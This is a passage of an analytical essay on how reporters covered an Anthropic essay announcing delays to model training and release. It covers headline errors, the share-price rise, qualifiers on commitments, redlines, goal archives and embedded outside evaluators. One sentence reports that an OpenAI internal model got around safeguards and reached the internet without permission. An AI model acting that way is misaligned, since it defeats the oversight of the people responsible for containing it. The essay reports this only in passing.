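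| Eadicicco (CNN) | Release of advanced models | General release of new advanced models |
| Johnson (CyberScoop) | Its latest frontier model | Release, with the six weeks attached to it |

CNN's version is correct, even though it differs from the AP's. Anthropic had paused both releases and training, and the two outlets led with different items from the same list. Nolan's article in Fortune is less clear. The headline on the page mentioned only Anthropic's "next AI model", while the one Fortune supplied for search engines and social media specified the model's release. Nolan then opened with the release of the next model and went straight on to the training delay, as if they were the same decision.

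Johnson made a mistake when he wrote that Anthropic was delaying the model's release and limiting employees' use of it, and that this gave researchers six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The six weeks applied to a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain. But he also quoted Amodei's sentences about releases and internal use in full, so a careful reader could have spotted the mistake.

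This confusion affects what people will later accuse Anthropic of. Suppose the company improves its classifiers and releases a new model in mid-December. It would have done what Amodei described, but Johnson's readers would think it had broken a six-week promise. If it instead began pretraining in December, it would have broken its announced delay, but someone who had read only CNN's headline would have no reason to object.

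A smaller flaw in the AP headline is that it refers to Anthropic's "latest" model, which most people would take to mean the newest Claude they can use. Nobody lost access to that model. The training delay would push back the release of a future model, which ordinary customers would notice only months later, if at all.

The AP also broadened Amodei's denial. He wrote that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident "or a credible concern that such an incident had occurred". The AP reported that it was "not due to a specific security incident or concern". Anthropic was plainly concerned about its security, since it had just judged that security inadequate for the next model. Lotz reports that OpenAI gave a different kind of reason for delaying its own training in September, after one of its internal models got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

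### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the essay, up 15.9%, according to ABC News. It was the first time they had closed above $100 since the company listed on 19 November. Semblen found that eight outlets reported the rise, but only four reported Amodei's proposal to let government block risky training or releases. Those counts are rough, because the AP also quoted the proposal and is not among the four.

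The price rise shows that investors did not panic and that they saw enough good news elsewhere to outweigh whatever they thought the delay would cost. It can't show that they liked the delay, or even that the delay affected the price.

The market had been closed since Friday, and Nolan reports that rumours spread over the weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors who believed the rumours might have bought shares because the model seemed so powerful, or sold for fear of what the government would do. Anthropic said the next day that its encryption result had no practical consequences for today's security systems. The first 7% of the rise came at the opening bell, so it reflected the rumours as well as the essay. More than half of the day's gain came later, when both were already public. Shares in a company that listed eleven days earlier also tend to be volatile.

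Even if the essay caused the rise, investors could have had several reasons for buying. They may have thought that better security made an expensive scandal less likely, or that a company willing to wait must already have strong unreleased models. Reporters also disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed, so some buyers may have been reacting to a pause in sales and others to a pause in training. The rise is not evidence about whether Anthropic's next model will be any safer.

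### Labels that travel with the promise

Anthropic marks some of its statements as less than firm, including the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and the 14-day wait, which Amodei called an experiment. Reporters made clear that the wait was an experiment. Lotz wrote of an "experimental" wait, Johnson wrote that Anthropic "will experiment with" one, and Nolan called it a trial. Most of the reports also kept the phrase "at least six weeks", though Johnson's headline left it out.

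By contrast, none of the seven newsrooms compared in February mentioned the competitor clause, which was in a footnote. The comparison is small, and the cases also differ in that the clause was old by then and the experiment was new. But it suggests that reporters are more likely to repeat a qualification if it is part of the sentence they want to quote, and companies could easily put it there.

Journalists can also apply a label too broadly, as CNN did in February when it called Anthropic's whole framework "nonbinding." The word changed what journalists wrote, but it left CNN's readers thinking that Anthropic had promised even less than it had.

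### Redlines and the archive of goals

A redline is a copy of a document with every addition and deletion marked. It lets a reader check a revision without relying on the company's summary, which in October 2024 left out the competitor clause. The redline is a better place to start than the change log for finding out what changed.

Few people seem to compare versions of a commitment. There is no sign that the marked-up copy of May 2025 changed what any general news outlet or official wrote, and Sanders quoted an outdated promise even though the record of versions was public. Specialists do use marked-up copies, so the changes may reach the public when a reporter calls a specialist for comment.

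It would help if news organisations also published redlines of their stories. Lotz's morning report mentioned that Anthropic had paused model launches and brought in outside evaluators. By mid-afternoon, Axios had published a version that included neither, and the editor's note mentioned only "additional information throughout". Readers of the later version couldn't tell that Axios had removed the release pause, which was CNN's main story.

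Anthropic's archive of Roadmap goals lets a reader compare a goal's original wording and target date with what happened. Without an archive, a company can delete a goal it is about to miss, and an outsider looking at the current list won't know the goal was ever there. The archive is less useful for checking success, since Anthropic decides whether it has met each goal.

Johnson, Lotz, Deutscher, Nolan and the AP's reporter did not mention the archive or any redline, and had little reason to, because the essay they were covering belongs to neither system. The release pause would have been easier to follow if Anthropic had entered it in the archive as a goal, with a standard for the classifiers to meet and a date for reviewing them.

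### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei gave the best argument for outside evaluators in his first essay on pacing, in September. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, notes this in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) and takes it as a concession that a long report may be incomplete. Redlines and archives don't reveal such omissions, because they show changes only to what a company has published.

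Johnson reports that Anthropic has since given "employee-like access" to METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The terms vary by evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, Anthropic said it could not veto reports by the six METR staff embedded at the company, but could require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A reader who sees the word "embedded" therefore needs to know which evaluator it refers to and what that evaluator may publish.

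The press made this arrangement sound firmer than it is. In September, Fortune reported it under the headline *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). In November, Amodei described it as something Anthropic had "voluntarily and unilaterally committed to". Anthropic had also called its earlier pause commitment "unilateral", and it withdrew that commitment after two and a half years.

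Still, outside evaluators are the only one of these features that clearly changed an ordinary news story. The AP's report on the delay includes METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's view that much of the speedup comes from AI's own help. At Anthropic's invitation, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to make the estimate. Without it, the AP would have had only Amodei's account of the company's pace. The reporter simplified the finding a little, writing first that Anthropic was developing its "AI systems" twice as quickly and adding later that the estimate covered "well specified tasks".

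That estimate concerns the speed of progress, not whether Anthropic has kept a promise. Five reporters described the delay at length, but none cited an evaluator who had confirmed it.

The effect on officials is harder to see. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and on 29 September the White House Accord called for an outside auditor or evaluator at every company that signed. Amodei notes that the Accord "advocated similar steps", and the timing is consistent with Anthropic's example having helped. But people were already discussing outside evaluators, and officials who copy a practice aren't necessarily using it to check what a company has promised.

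The official reactions that Semblen collected were mostly about policy. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar renewed their call to ban superintelligent AI, and Germany's digital minister doubted that slowing down at Europe's expense was a good idea. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, came closest to checking the text. He said that Anthropic's draft bill set a lower threshold for a frontier model than Amodei's essay implied. He was comparing the essay with a bill that someone had leaked, rather than one Anthropic had published to help people hold it accountable.

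The training delay will give reporters an easy opportunity to question the evaluators. In January they could ask METR whether Anthropic has begun pretraining its next model and what start date it had originally planned. METR might not be free to answer, but readers would still learn something from a refusal about how much outsiders can check.
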